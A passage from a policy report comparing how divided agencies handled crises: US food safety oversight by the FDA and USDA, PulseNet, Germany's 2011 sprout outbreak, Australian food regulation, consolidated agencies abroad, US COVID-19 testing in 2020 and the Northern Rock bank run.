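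The older disputes are also mixed evidence. Stuart Pape, who worked in the FDA commissioner's office in the late 1970s, still had a binder labelled "FDA/USDA Turf Battle", but said the agencies get along fine most of the time. The seafood dispute was plainly about turf. In 2005, when people caught bovine tuberculosis from cheese, the FDA's David Acheson asked USDA's animal protection staff to help keep infected cattle from crossing the Mexican border. They replied that they could not help because the disease was making people sick, not animals. Acheson blamed a jurisdictional breakdown, but the staff could equally have been reading the law honestly.

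In other cases, the FDA had trouble getting onto farms. Pig farmers blocked its investigators during a salmonella outbreak in 2015. In 2018, contaminated romaine lettuce sickened more than 200 people and killed five, and investigators suspected a cattle feedlot beside an irrigation canal. The FDA could test the canal but, according to STAT, had no authority to test the cattle. Stephen Ostroff, who then led the agency's food safety work, said it got access months later, after long discussions, and tested a few dozen of more than 100,000 animals. But according to the FDLI article, the FDA's investigation report shows no sampling at the feedlot.

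That article also disputes the legal premise. The FDA has long treated live animals raised for food as "food" under its main statute, and has used that reading to enter ranches and check for misuse of animal drugs. The few courts that have considered this reading have upheld it. The FDA apparently has never publicly claimed the same authority on a ranch or poultry farm to investigate an outbreak of foodborne illness. An objector could say that the law lets inspectors examine food for its own safety, whereas they would examine cattle beside a lettuce field only as a possible source of contamination. The article answers that courts read public health statutes broadly.

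If the article is right, the FDA has been acting as if it lacked a power that it probably has. One reason may be that sending investigators to cattle farms would antagonise USDA and the farmers it serves. A staff shortage is at least as likely a reason. The FDA struggles to inspect the food factories it already covers and has little experience with livestock farms, so its managers have good reason to avoid a new duty that a court might take away.

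During the H5N1 outbreak, health officials seem to have deferred to agricultural agencies more than they fought them. USDA, the CDC and the FDA appeared together at briefings, but KFF Health News found that agricultural agencies took the lead. Weld County's public health director wrote that Colorado was treating the outbreak primarily as an agricultural issue, "(rightly so)", and secondarily as a public health issue. Because USDA dominated the response, it had little need to defend its authority. As a result, officials put questions about cows ahead of questions about workers.

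The Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that Congress created to support the FDA, interviewed the FDA's partners about the outbreak. The FDA requested and paid for the project. The foundation's October 2025 report describes gaps "both real and perceived". Interviewees described a lack of trust, rules that did not fit together, authority that agencies hardly used, trouble with testing and data sharing, and a hesitant industry. The foundation says that some of these problems "appeared to slow" the response, but it did not measure the delay. Because the interviewees had worked with the FDA, their accounts may favor its view of events.

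The foundation's most practical proposal is for agencies to agree beforehand on the points at which the lead agency should change, and to rehearse the change. An outbreak may begin as a problem of animal health and become one of human health. In the dairy outbreak, one such point might have been the first human infection, which Texas reported a week after USDA's announcement. The proposal is sensible but untested, and a new lead agency would still have needed the farmer's permission to enter the farm.

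### Agreements and the 2011 law

USDA and the FDA have made many agreements to share information and divide work. In 2005 GAO counted 71 agreements on food safety among federal agencies and found that the agencies tracked them poorly. Agreements work best when they divide responsibility for a specific product. For example, the FDA and USDA both wanted control of meat grown from animal cells and eventually agreed to oversee it jointly. An agreement is weaker when the agency promising help lacks the power to provide it. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, USDA's livestock health agency, has promised to support FSIS in outbreak investigations, but the FDLI article doubts that it could press an investigation when the animals themselves are healthy.

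The White House set up a Food Safety Working Group in 2009, but the group later stopped meeting, according to Food Engineering. GAO recommended in January 2017 that the White House develop a national food safety strategy but received no comment, according to GAO's *Improving Federal Oversight of Food Safety*. Food Safety Magazine's *National Food Safety Strategy Would Help Reduce Foodborne Illness in US* reported that eight years later, officials at the White House budget office still had no plans for one.

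The CDC, USDA and the Department of the Interior set up a One Health Coordination Unit in 2024 for diseases that pass between animals and people. It planned a working group on disease surveillance but paused it because of competing priorities, including the New World screwworm, a livestock parasite. Experts in GAO's July 2026 review noted that such joint bodies are informal or have no authority to direct other agencies. They suggested a new leadership group and said its authority would depend partly on where it was placed. In the White House, it could direct agencies and money but might not survive a change of president. In a department, it would be more secure but have less power.

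The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 strengthened the FDA's half of the system without changing how the two agencies divide the work. It shifted the FDA's attention from reacting to outbreaks to preventing them, and required companies to identify and control hazards in their own plants. The FDA has since issued nine main rules. By January 2026 it had completed 41 of the 46 requirements that GAO identified in the parts of the law it reviewed. One of the five unfinished requirements was a system for tracing food through the supply chain, which officials expected to establish by July 2028, more than 17 years after the law passed.

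Nobody knows how much illness the nine rules have prevented. The FDA has mostly measured whether companies comply with three of them, and GAO found that the agency had no process for assessing the results of all nine. Estimates of foodborne illness have not clearly fallen in decades, but laboratories have become better at finding cases, which could hide an improvement.

### PulseNet

The evidence of success is stronger for PulseNet than for the agreements or the 2011 law. The CDC started the network with state laboratories in 1996, three years after separate laboratories were slow to recognise a deadly outbreak from hamburgers. A participating laboratory isolates bacteria from a patient, reads their DNA by a standard method, and uploads the result to a shared database. CDC staff look for closely matching strains in different states, and investigators then ask the patients what they ate. USDA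 and FDA laboratories add strains from food and factories, so a match can point to a product. The network linked scattered illnesses in the 2006 spinach outbreak.

In *An Economic Evaluation of PulseNet*, Scharff and colleagues (2016) took advantage of the fact that states had adopted the network at different times. They estimated its effect by comparing changes in reported illness with states' use of it, then scaled up the result to account for unreported cases. They concluded that PulseNet prevents about 276,000 illnesses a year, nearly all of them from salmonella, and saves $507 million in medical costs and lost work. Public health agencies spent $7.3 million a year on it. The researchers separately estimated that faster recalls saved a further $37 million. Most of the benefit therefore came from companies and regulators learning from outbreaks, and from companies taking more care because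 investigators were more likely to catch them.

That larger part is also harder to verify. States that used PulseNet heavily may have had better health departments in other ways, and meat plants were adopting new hygiene rules in the same years. The CDC has estimated that there are about 29 salmonella cases for each one confirmed, so scaling up for unreported illness magnifies any error. CDC staff who worked on PulseNet also helped write the study. But recalls also benefit states that contributed little to the database, so the comparison would understate PulseNet's effect. Even if the true saving were a tenth of $507 million, it would be about seven times what the agencies spent.

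PulseNet avoids several of the obstacles that slowed the H5N1 response. All its laboratories use the same method, so results from different states can be compared directly. They upload results routinely, before anyone knows there is an outbreak, so no official has to decide whether a suspicion is strong enough to share. Sharing also helps state laboratories do their own job, because they learn whether their patients belong to a larger outbreak. The hospital with the faulty AI assistant had no similar way to find out whether other hospitals were seeing the same odd doses.

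The network can identify a strain but cannot require anyone to give investigators access to their property. In the romaine investigation, canal water contained the outbreak strain, but evidence about the neighbouring cattle remained limited.

### Plans for a single agency

In 2015, Barack Obama's budget plan proposed merging FSIS with the FDA's food safety staff in the Department of Health and Human Services. Donald Trump's 2018 reorganisation plan proposed putting the merged agency in USDA instead. Congress enacted neither merger. Since the late 1990s, Rosa DeLauro and Richard Durbin have also introduced several versions of the Safe Food Act, which would create an independent agency, but Congress has not passed it. Several experts told STAT that a single agency would clearly improve public health, but they thought industry interests and political rivalry made one unlikely, though other countries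 have managed a merger.

GAO blames the fragmented system for inconsistent oversight, ineffective coordination and wasted resources, as quoted in Food Safety News' *Government Accountability Office says the country needs a unified food safety system* (2025). Its examples include two salmonella outbreaks in 2024, one from cucumbers and one from cured meats, which together caused 650 confirmed illnesses, according to Food Politics' *The GAO on food safety* (2025). The outbreaks show that the same bacteria can reach people through foods with different regulators. They are weaker evidence that divided oversight made anyone ill, because each food had one clear regulator.

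Timothy Lytton, a law professor at Georgia State University who wrote *Outbreak* (2019), a history of American food safety, doubts that reorganisation is the main need. Meat inspectors and FDA investigators do different work under different laws, and a merger would not make them interchangeable. He puts more weight on finding and investigating outbreaks, the work that PulseNet supports. The FDLI article partly agrees. It finds that the FDA and FSIS are seldom confused about who regulates what, even where the boundaries look silly, and that the serious problem is the farm, for which no agency has accepted responsibility. But it calls for Congress to assign that responsibility, which would be a structural change even without a merger.

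Reorganisation also takes time away from other work. When GAO asked why parts of the 2011 law remained unfinished, FDA officials cited competing priorities and the agency's reorganisation in October 2024. That reorganisation can explain only the last part of a long delay, but it was a much smaller change than merging two agencies from different departments would be.

Neither president's plan would have put the infected cattle, their milk and the people who milked them under one department. Obama's would have left USDA responsible for the cattle and Health and Human Services responsible for the milk and the workers' health, as they were in 2024. Trump's would have moved responsibility for the milk to USDA, a different department from the CDC staff who were looking for human cases.

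## Food safety in Germany, Australia and countries that merged their agencies

Other rich countries also divide food safety between agencies, and several have reorganised those agencies in ways that the US Congress has refused to. The outbreaks of dangerous E. coli from American spinach in 2006 and German sprouts in 2011 allow a fairly close comparison. In both countries, agricultural and health agencies shared the work with state governments.

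### Spinach and sprouts

Bagged raw spinach sickened at least 276 people in North America in 2006 and killed five. The FDA quickly told Americans not to eat fresh spinach, and investigators traced the contamination to one packing plant in California and one farm. The German outbreak was far larger, with 3,842 cases, according to the consumer campaign group foodwatch (2013), and 53 deaths. Many patients developed haemolytic uraemic syndrome, a serious kidney condition.

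A published comparison of the two outbreaks drew on about 300 newspaper articles, more than 250 other documents, and interviews in 2015 and 2016 with 23 people in the United States and 13 in Germany. Americans had mostly treated their outbreak as a farming problem, while Germans had treated theirs as a disease that investigators took too long to trace.

The changes that followed matched these views. Californian growers wrote safety standards for water, soil and animals on farms, and government inspectors checked that farms followed them. Two years later, companies that had signed up to the standards grew over 99% of the state's leafy greens. Germany wrote down a procedure for setting up a joint crisis team and modernised disease reporting. In 2013 the European Union required sprout growers to test for E. coli. Many interviewees called divided authority a major obstacle, but neither the United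 States nor Germany tried to merge its agencies.

The structure of the two industries may explain as much as the officials' views. Four companies controlled almost 90% of the American market for fresh-cut salad, so a few executives could commit nearly the whole industry, while about 100 small firms grew sprouts across the European Union. The German government also had limited power to impose new rules, because the Union writes food safety law and the German states carry it out. The researcher read only English-language newspapers, a weak basis for judging how Germans discussed the outbreak. It is also unclear whether the American response was better, since investigators have traced dozens of later outbreaks to leafy greens.

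### How Germany found the sprouts

Three federal bodies worked on the German outbreak. The Robert Koch Institute, which tracks infectious disease, studied the patients. The Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) judged how dangerous particular foods were, and the Federal Office of Consumer Protection and Food Safety (BVL) coordinated food safety measures. Germany had created the BfR and BVL in 2002, after mad cow disease, to keep scientific advice separate from decisions. The 16 states inspected food and investigated outbreaks, with help from about 400 local health departments. In its final report, the Robert Koch Institute (2011) covered only the illness and left the tracing of food to others.

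The institute's first interviews with patients suggested that the source of the outbreak was tomatoes, lettuce, cucumbers or something people ate with them. An official in Hamburg then announced that Spanish cucumbers were the source, before anyone had identified the strain of E. coli found on them. That strain turned out to be different from the one making people ill, and Spanish growers demanded compensation for their losses.

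*German Outbreak of Escherichia Coli O104* compares 26 patients who had the kidney condition with 81 other people. Cucumbers were a reasonable suspect, because 88% of the patients remembered eating them and only 25% remembered eating sprouts, which are often a garnish that people forget. The odds of having eaten sprouts were still 5.8 times as high among patients as in the comparison group, but with so few patients the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 29. The investigators also studied diners at a restaurant, using its recipes to work out what they had eaten without relying on the diners' memories.

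State agencies ran separate investigations for weeks, and some were reluctant to share their data with other states or the federal government. This is better evidence of poor coordination than the cucumber announcement, which is weak evidence because Hamburg could have avoided the mistake by waiting for its own test.

On 3 June the federal food ministry set up a joint task force of experts from five states, BVL and BfR, with help from the Robert Koch Institute and the European Food Safety Authority. BVL's *Report on the results of the German EHEC Task Force* describes two parallel searches. One group traced the suppliers of every salad ingredient and raw vegetable served at five places where several people had fallen ill. The other started with a sprout grower in Lower Saxony and checked whether his deliveries had reached any of those places. Both searches pointed to that grower.

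The searches needed information from health officials, who knew where patients had eaten, and from food inspectors, who could get the delivery records.

The task force probably gets too much credit for finding the source. Lower Saxony's agriculture minister, Gert Lindemann, publicly named the sprouts on 5 June, two days after the ministry set up the task force. A new team is unlikely to have traced every salad ingredient from five places in two days, and it could trace a grower's deliveries only once someone suspected that grower. State investigators had probably done much of the work already. They also had more patients and more shared meals to compare than Hamburg had when it blamed cucumbers.

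By then most of the harm had happened. The Robert Koch Institute estimated that 90% of infections had occurred by 23 May, according to foodwatch. The nationwide warning came on 10 June. If the 90% share also applies to the recorded cases, even a fully effective warning on 3 June could have prevented at most about 380 of them, and probably far fewer.

Joint work had a clearer benefit in tracing the seeds. In late June, people in France fell ill with the same strain. BfR's *EHEC outbreak 2011* reports that a batch of Egyptian fenugreek seeds used in France had also reached the farm in Lower Saxony through the same German distributor. German federal authorities said in a statement reprinted by Bionity that regional authorities had withdrawn the suspect batches from sale. The French cases gave investigators a second trail to compare with the first, which no change in German organisation could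 have provided.

The officials acted without the physical proof that a food laboratory would normally want. Food Safety News' *Outbreak* (2011) reported that European officials had tested more than 10,000 food samples without finding the strain. BfR's *Bedeutung von Sprossen und Keimlingen sowie Samen zur Sprossenherstellung* lists one exception, an opened packet of sprouts from a patient's kitchen waste, but the patient could have contaminated it. The case against sprouts therefore depended mainly on what patients had eaten and who had supplied it. Food safety officials accepted this evidence from their colleagues in public health. Federal authorities issued the warning the day before BfR's *EHEC outbreak* (2011) announced that the institute's laboratory had confirmed the strain in the packet.

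BVL called the task force a "recipe of success", but BVL had coordinated it. German officials interviewed years later also praised the daily meetings of federal, state and local staff. Yet the authorities disbanded the task force after a month. By the time the comparison was published, they had re-formed it only once, for a norovirus outbreak in 2012. American officials had more practice because PulseNet found more outbreaks for their agencies to investigate together.

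### One food code and many enforcers

Australia and New Zealand share many food standards, but separate authorities enforce them. Food Standards Australia New Zealand drafts the standards, and Australian and New Zealand ministers approve them. According to a Parliament of Australia report, the Australian states and territories agreed to a national approach in 2000. State agencies and local councils do much of the enforcement, and Victoria alone has 79 local authorities responsible for food.

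The Food Regulation Standing Committee, a group of senior officials, asked consultants to find out where enforcement differed. The resulting report, *Key areas of inconsistency in food regulation* (2021), draws on 47 submissions, including 24 from food businesses and nine from government agencies. About three-quarters of respondents called inconsistency a somewhat major or significant issue.

Some differences between states are hard to defend on safety grounds. School canteen guidelines in New South Wales class unsweetened flavoured water as an everyday drink, while those in Queensland class it as one to avoid. Every state and territory except New South Wales requires childcare centres to have a documented and audited food safety programme. One company employed people in each state solely to maintain that state's version of its safety programme and file its reports. The owner said these employees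 could otherwise have worked on making the food safer.

Respondents nevertheless found the authorities very consistent in recalls and investigations of foodborne illness. This is probably because regulators agree that salmonella is dangerous but may disagree about whether a health claim on a label is misleading. They also have more to lose in a recall, since a slow authority could be blamed for illness in another state, while a council that interprets a labelling rule unusually mostly causes trouble for companies. The study did not test these explanations, and its respondents were volunteers who gave almost no information about costs.

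Respondents blamed the problems with labels on unclear wording in the shared code, different interpretations and weak enforcement. The Implementation Subcommittee for Food Regulation is supposed to keep enforcement consistent, but it cannot change policy when it finds a problem.

Regulators said much the same in a survey by Mangalam, Hodges and Sharpington (2020), reported in *Theory Paper on Contemporary Regulatory Models*. Twelve regulators and one government department replied. Most of the regulators said the subcommittee lacked the authority to ensure consistency, since it could not tell a state how to apply a standard. They seem to have wanted a stronger subcommittee, but most opposed letting it guide and direct decisions about regulators' own purposes, structures and powers.

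That answer fits the idea that agencies protect their autonomy, but it also fits a deliberate political choice, because the system exists partly to let each state set its own priorities. The Food Regulation Standing Committee's consultants wrote that complete uniformity between Australia and New Zealand was neither practical nor desirable. Governments therefore agreed to some of the inconsistency, though presumably not in the case of flavoured water.

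Shortages of money and staff explain some of the delay in fixing unclear rules. Food Safety News' *Food law under review in Australia, New Zealand is first in decades* (2020) reported that the standard-setter's operating budget had fallen in real terms. Businesses complained that a proposal on novel foods, begun in December 2012, was still unresolved. Regulators told Mangalam and colleagues that the subcommittee relied on volunteers and that the standing committee's crowded agenda delayed policy decisions. More staff could clear the backlog, but would not resolve policy disagreements between states, such as those over canteens.

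*Ensuring Consistency across Australia and New Zealand's Bi National Food Regulatory System* (Mangalam and Hodges, 2022) attributes most of the inconsistency to highly prescriptive laws. That explanation fits poorly with complaints about rules that were too vague. The paper proposes a voluntary code of practice that regulators and industry would write together. Writing it might help regulators discover where they interpret the standards differently, but because the code would be voluntary, each state could still ignore the others.

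### Seven countries that reorganised

In 2004 GAO interviewed senior officials, food companies and consumer groups in seven countries that had reorganised their food safety agencies. GAO's *Experiences of Seven Countries in Consolidating Their Food Safety Systems* (2005) defines consolidation broadly, as moving a food safety function and its resources from two or more agencies into one, so the reforms it covers are quite different from each other.

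| Country | Main change | Start-up cost | What officials reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Moved inspections from three departments into one agency in 1997 | C$25m, about 7% of the agency's budget | Lower operating costs; retirements cost it experienced managers |
| Denmark | Moved almost all food inspection into one agency by 2000 | 204.5m kroner, about 21% of the agency's budget | More consistent enforcement; fewer inspections during the move |
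| Germany | Created a coordinating office and a scientific institute in 2002 | Not significant | Better communication in food scares |
| Ireland | Gave a new authority oversight of more than 50 bodies from 1998 | 1.5m Irish pounds | Clearer accountability for inspections |
| Netherlands | Placed two inspectorates under one authority in 2002 | About €5m, or 3% of the agency's budget | Less duplication; more staff left |
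| New Zealand | Moved staff from two ministries into one authority in 2002 | About NZ$2m | Better coordination; former health staff struggled to fit in |
| Britain | Created the Food Standards Agency in 2000 and moved meat inspection into it | About £9m, or 8% of the agency's budget | Better oversight of local inspectors |

Denmark came closest to a full merger. Ireland's system was closer to coordination under a supervisor. Inspectors stayed with their existing employers, which signed contracts setting the number and methods of inspections. Ireland's new authority met each employer at least three times a year and used separate audits to check whether it had met its contract.

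Officials in every country said the benefits had exceeded the costs or probably would, and industry and consumer groups also reported improvements. In Canada and Denmark, one inspector could check a factory that had previously needed two or more. But none of the countries had formally compared its new system with the old one. Canada's estimate that operating spending fell by 10% came from a senior official's knowledge of the budget, and GAO could not determine whether most of the figures it received were reliable. Several of the new agencies were only two or three years old.

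The choice of countries also limits the findings. GAO selected rich countries that American officials agreed had consolidated in the previous ten years, and did not compare them with similar countries that had kept their agencies separate. Many of its sources ran the new agencies and had good reason to call them a success. USDA and the FDA's parent department, which objected to the study, also had an interest in the matter. They pointed to the lack of cost-benefit analysis and the much smaller size of the seven countries, and both said they were already working together effectively.

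The best example of a benefit from merging agencies is Canada's response to mad cow disease in 2003. The Canadian agency was responsible for both animal health and food inspection, and officials said its staff knew their roles. An international review also found the investigation thorough and timely. But Canada was dealing mainly with a disease in cattle and did not have to find a contaminated food through reports from patients, which was the hard part of the German outbreak.

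Germany's experience shows the risk of relying on early impressions. German officials told GAO that before 2002 federal agencies and states had sometimes given the public conflicting information, and that communication had since improved. They cited the response to acrylamide, a carcinogen that can form when people fry or bake starchy food, but that response did not require officials to trace the substance to a particular farm within days. In 2011 the states still held much of the evidence, and the separation of scientific advice from decisions added another barrier between officials who needed to work together.

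In 2008 GAO studied Canada, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands and Britain again, along with Japan and the European Union. It asked how they measured the effectiveness of their reorganised systems but did not evaluate how they managed those systems, according to *GAO looks abroad for food-safety oversight lessons* from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota.

Some governments soon moved their new agencies to different ministries. The Netherlands moved its authority from the health ministry to the agriculture ministry after a year, and Denmark moved its agency out of the agriculture ministry in 2004. New Zealand seems to have given up its separate food safety authority, since by 2021 a food business that operated in more than one council area had to register with the Ministry for Primary Industries. That change reduced the independence of food safety regulation but did not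 restore the old division between two ministries.

### Judging agencies by the illnesses they find

Comparing the number of illnesses before and after a merger can be misleading, because better detection raises the count and can hide an improvement, as it may have done in the United States. German epidemiologists were confident that their country had many more outbreaks than its authorities found. Countries also differ in what people eat, how many companies supply their food and how often doctors send samples to a laboratory, and seven countries are too few to separate these influences from the effect of a merger.

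Comparisons of this kind are more useful for disproving simple claims than for estimating the effects of a merger. The recalls in Australia and New Zealand are evidence that separate authorities can act together, though this evidence comes from the authorities themselves and the businesses they regulate. Germany's experience is evidence that creating a federal office does not make states share what they know. Neither case provides an estimate of how many illnesses a merger would prevent in the United States.

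Researchers could better test the effect of agency structure by measuring something it should affect directly, such as the number of days between the first reported patients and the first correct warning. They would have to compare many outbreaks within one country, before and after it reorganised, because the delay also depends on the food involved. Patients remember eating hamburgers much more easily than a few sprouts on a salad.

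## Coronavirus tests in 2020 and the Northern Rock bank run in 2007

Detailed records of two emergencies outside food safety show where delays occurred. In February 2020 the United States had only one authorised coronavirus test, and most public laboratories could not use it. When news of Northern Rock's trouble got out in September 2007, three British authorities had known about it for weeks but had no announcement ready.

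### Three months of American testing

The CDC usually develops the first American test for a new disease, because it is often the first to obtain samples. It sends kits to public health laboratories around the country. In an emergency, a new test needs an emergency use authorisation from the FDA, which requires less evidence than ordinary approval. The developer must show that the test may reasonably be expected to work and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. In early 2020, a laboratory that designed its own test also needed an authorisation.

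The dates below come from two reports by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) Office of Inspector General, *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022) and *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023).

| Date in 2020 | What happened | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 January | The FDA and CDC begin discussing a test; China publishes the virus's genome | A patient sample to check the test against |
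| 20 January | The CDC confirms the first American case | An authorised test |
| 4 February | The FDA authorises the CDC's test, a day after receiving the full application | Authorisation for any other test |
| 10–12 February | The CDC reports that one component fails at 10 laboratories, then at 26 | A repair |
| 15 February | The CDC reports faults in a second component and considers a workaround | Data showing that the workaround is safe |
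| 21 February | The CDC tells the FDA that only seven public laboratories are using the test | A second source of tests |
| 24 February | The laboratories' association asks the FDA to let some members use their own tests | The FDA's agreement |
| 26 February | The FDA lets laboratories leave out the first faulty component | New kits for laboratories with both faults |
| 28 February | The CDC has sent out corrected kits | Enough tests for a spreading epidemic |
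| 29 February | The FDA lets qualified laboratories start testing before they apply for authorisation | Virus samples for checking new tests |
| 16 March | The FDA makes a similar offer to commercial manufacturers and lets states oversee their own laboratories' tests | Testing supplies, which were running short |

The CDC's test was the only authorised one for 25 days, from 4 to 29 February.

### Careful agencies and too few tests

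The CDC did what it had done in earlier outbreaks, but faster. It had a working kit within two months of China publishing the genome, and it told the FDA about the faults in the first kits within days of sending them out. On 21 February it assured the FDA that the seven laboratories and its own in Atlanta were meeting the country's needs. The low number of confirmed cases made this easy to believe, but a shortage of tests also kept that number low.

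FDA staff learn to ask for proof that a test works, because a false negative can send an infected patient home. They let laboratories leave out the faulty component only after the CDC supplied data showing that results would still be accurate. Reviewers were on standby through the weekends to read the data without delay, according to an FDA official quoted by the HHS Office of Inspector General.

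The public laboratories checked the kits before testing patients, as federal rules require, and did not use those that failed. This protected patients from wrong results. But many laboratories did not know that they could ask the FDA to authorise their own tests.

Each of these steps is easy to defend, but nobody was responsible for the country's total supply of tests. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Work with the Tri-Agency Task Force for Emergency Diagnostics* notes that no single federal body oversaw everyone involved in emergency testing. The FDA and CDC had set up a joint task force in 2019 with the agency that regulates clinical laboratories. It first met about the coronavirus on 15 January and then generally met every week. But its job was to help laboratories use tests that the FDA had already authorised, and its remit did not include developing, making or distributing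 tests.

The FDA normally dealt with test developers and had little contact with the laboratories that used the tests. Although its staff met regularly with the CDC's, it learned from news reports that far fewer laboratories were testing than it had assumed. FDA staff told the inspector general that the task force had been useful for solving problems and finding the right expert. This favourable account comes from participants, but it is plausible for the narrow work the task force covered.

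### The faulty kit and the missing second test

The laboratory error would have happened regardless of the order of approvals. The CDC gave the job to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and a budget of $200,000 to $300,000 a year. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. Outside manufacturers could not supply viral material for at least two weeks, so another CDC laboratory made it alongside the test's ingredients. That laboratory normally kept the two apart because one can contaminate the other.

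CDC staff also worked from about four different versions of the quality checks and shipped the kits before finishing the checks. An FDA official who visited in February blamed contamination and judged the design sound. In December 2021, CDC scientists agreed about the contamination but also found a possible design flaw. Too few staff and poor quality control at the CDC explain the faulty kit better than problems between agencies do.

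The order in which tests were introduced was flawed because it left the country with no second test ready. The FDA expected the CDC's test to meet early needs while private developers prepared theirs. This plan might have attracted little criticism if the CDC's kit had worked, but a mistake in one laboratory left most of the country's public laboratories unable to test.

The delay caused by the order of approvals is harder to estimate. If the FDA had changed its rules on 10 February, when it first heard of the fault, laboratories with their own tests could have started using them up to 19 days earlier. But they needed samples of the virus to check those tests, and most developers had little access to samples until mid to late March. In the inspector general's survey, 173 of the 226 developers that had looked for such material reported at least some difficulty.

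The FDA also eased this problem on 29 February, by accepting fewer patient samples and more artificial ones, made by adding viral material to human specimens. Because it relaxed both requirements on the same day, the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

Within a week, seven laboratories told the FDA that they would start testing under the new rule. The same number of public laboratories had been using the CDC's test on 21 February, so an earlier change might have made a real difference while the outbreak was small. But seven is few for a country of 330 million people, which suggests that laboratories lacked more than permission. The number grew to 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May.

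Manufacturing probably added more tests than the new rule did, at least at first. The FDA had suggested adding two contractors to the CDC's authorisation and encouraged the CDC to let any laboratory use the resulting kits. Suppliers released more than a million tests in the first week of March and more than five million in the second, but laboratories short of chemicals or swabs could not necessarily run them.

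### Easier rules and bad tests

Letting developers start before the FDA had reviewed their tests also let bad tests onto the market. The worst problems were with antibody tests, which show whether someone has had the disease. From 16 March the FDA let companies sell these without authorisation if they had checked the tests themselves and met a few other conditions. By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market under this policy. On 4 May, after many had performed worse than their makers claimed, the FDA required manufacturers to apply for authorisation within 10 business days of notifying the agency. Nobody knows how many people used the poor tests or what harm they did.

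Most manufacturers of tests for current infection ignored the FDA's offer to let them sell first and apply later. One that accepted found that insurers would not pay for a test without formal authorisation. Authorisation also gave some protection against lawsuits. The FDA could not remove these reasons for wanting authorisation by letting companies sell before they had it.

In August 2020 the health department went further and told the FDA not to require advance review of tests that laboratories develop for their own use. The department later withdrew that policy, as the law firm Maynard Nexsen's *HHS Withdraws Policy Concerning* describes. In November 2021 the FDA closed to new developers its own policies that let them start offering tests before review.

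The more lasting changes are meant to get information to the FDA sooner. In May 2022 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the CDC and laboratory associations, which it used to contact laboratories during the monkeypox outbreak that year. The CDC finished its general plan for escalating responses in April 2022 and added guidance on managing laboratories in July. The HHS Office of Inspector General also urged the FDA and its federal partners to consider signing contracts with manufacturers before an emergency and certifying laboratories in advance, so they could start testing at once. The FDA agreed with the recommendations.

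The growth in testing during March 2020, when several obstacles were disappearing at once, is still the best evidence for any of these remedies. The monkeypox outbreak is weaker evidence. The agencies used their new channel, but scientists had known that virus for decades, so nobody had to design a first test from a newly published genome.

### Northern Rock and the three authorities

According to The Independent, Britain's arrangement for handling a banking crisis dated from 1997, when Gordon Brown, then chancellor, made the Bank of England independent. Under a written memorandum of understanding, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised individual banks, the Bank of England looked after the stability of the whole financial system, and the Treasury was responsible for the law and the overall structure. A standing committee brought the three together. In a rescue, the FSA would know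 most about the troubled bank's condition, the Bank of England would lend the money, and the chancellor would have to authorise the loan.

By 2007 Northern Rock was the UK's fifth-largest mortgage lender. UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) explains that the lender had funded its growth by borrowing in wholesale markets, where banks and large investors lend to each other. These markets seized up on 9 August 2007. Within days the FSA told the Bank of England and the Treasury that Northern Rock would be in difficulty if the markets did not recover. Over the next month Northern Rock failed to raise money or find a buyer, so it needed a loan from the Bank.

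At 8.30pm on Thursday 13 September, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked for and received emergency support. Officials settled the terms overnight and announced them at 7am the next day, according to the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*. For those ten and a half hours, customers knew that their bank needed rescuing but had no official account of the terms. Long queues formed outside branches that day, and the bank's website later crashed. On Monday 17 September, the chancellor, Alistair Darling, announced that the government would guarantee all deposits (Mor, 2018, *Bank rescues of 2007-09*).

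Joining the queue was reasonable, because deposit insurance left even small savers to bear part of any loss and they could not count on getting the rest quickly. Mayes's *Lessons from the Northern Rock Episode* lists coordination in a crisis among the lessons, along with the need to keep depositors from losing access to their money. Even a perfectly timed announcement of a loan might have alarmed savers, since it would have confirmed that the bank was in trouble. The government's guarantee removed their reason to queue.

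### Who was in charge

The Treasury Committee reported in January 2008 that the three-body arrangement had failed significantly and lacked a clear leadership structure. It thought Darling had been right to authorise the loan, but that the authorities and the bank should have completed and announced the support within hours of deciding on it, instead of taking days. Senior officials from the three bodies had also failed to plan how to announce a guarantee for depositors, and no single body was responsible for making sure there was a plan.

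The House of Commons Treasury Committee held Northern Rock's directors mainly responsible for the bank's troubles and found that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty as supervisor. It did not blame the crisis mainly on poor coordination. Better coordination in September could not have undone years of risky borrowing, but it might have prevented a run in which savers heard the news before the authorities were ready.

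The authorities' task was also harder because Britain had no special legal procedure for taking control of a failing bank while keeping savers' money safe and available. The committee recommended creating one. Without it, the authorities could only lend to Northern Rock, guarantee its deposits or hope for a buyer, and even a strong leader would have had to choose among those options.

Inexperience is a weaker explanation for the failure in September. The Treasury's review found that most of the team it assembled after the collapse had to learn on the job, according to Bdaily (2012), but that finding is more about the aftermath than the weeks before the run. The three authorities had also tested their response to a national bank crisis together in 2004, as Bdaily's *Treasury were 'flat-footed' over Rock* (2009) reported. Such an exercise is of little use unless someone has to correct the faults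 it reveals, and Edward Leigh, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, said "nothing much was done" about the lack of preparation that this one had exposed at the Treasury.

### New powers and new duties

Parliament created the missing procedure in the Banking Act 2009. The Act put the Bank of England in charge of most of the process, including selling a failing bank, while the Treasury kept decisions about public ownership. The Financial Services Act 2012 then abolished the FSA. A new Prudential Regulation Authority under the Bank of England took over supervising banks, and a separate Financial Conduct Authority became responsible for how firms treat their customers.

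The 2012 act also requires the two regulators to coordinate their work, and the Bank to tell the Treasury when a problem may put public money at risk. The Bank and the Treasury must keep a memorandum on handling crises, and in some circumstances the Treasury can give the Bank orders once public money is at stake. The new system still relies on written agreements, but the law now settles some questions that officials had left open in 2007.

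This went further than the committee had asked. In 2008 it wanted a single authority, other than the FSA, to handle failing banks. But it opposed dismantling the three-body arrangement and valued some "creative tension" between regulators. Later that year it warned that legislation would not solve every problem, according to Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2008). Relations between the three bodies did not improve at once. MPA's *Treasury calls for clearer responsibilities* reported the committee's concern that they had stopped publishing their reform papers jointly and no longer shared them.

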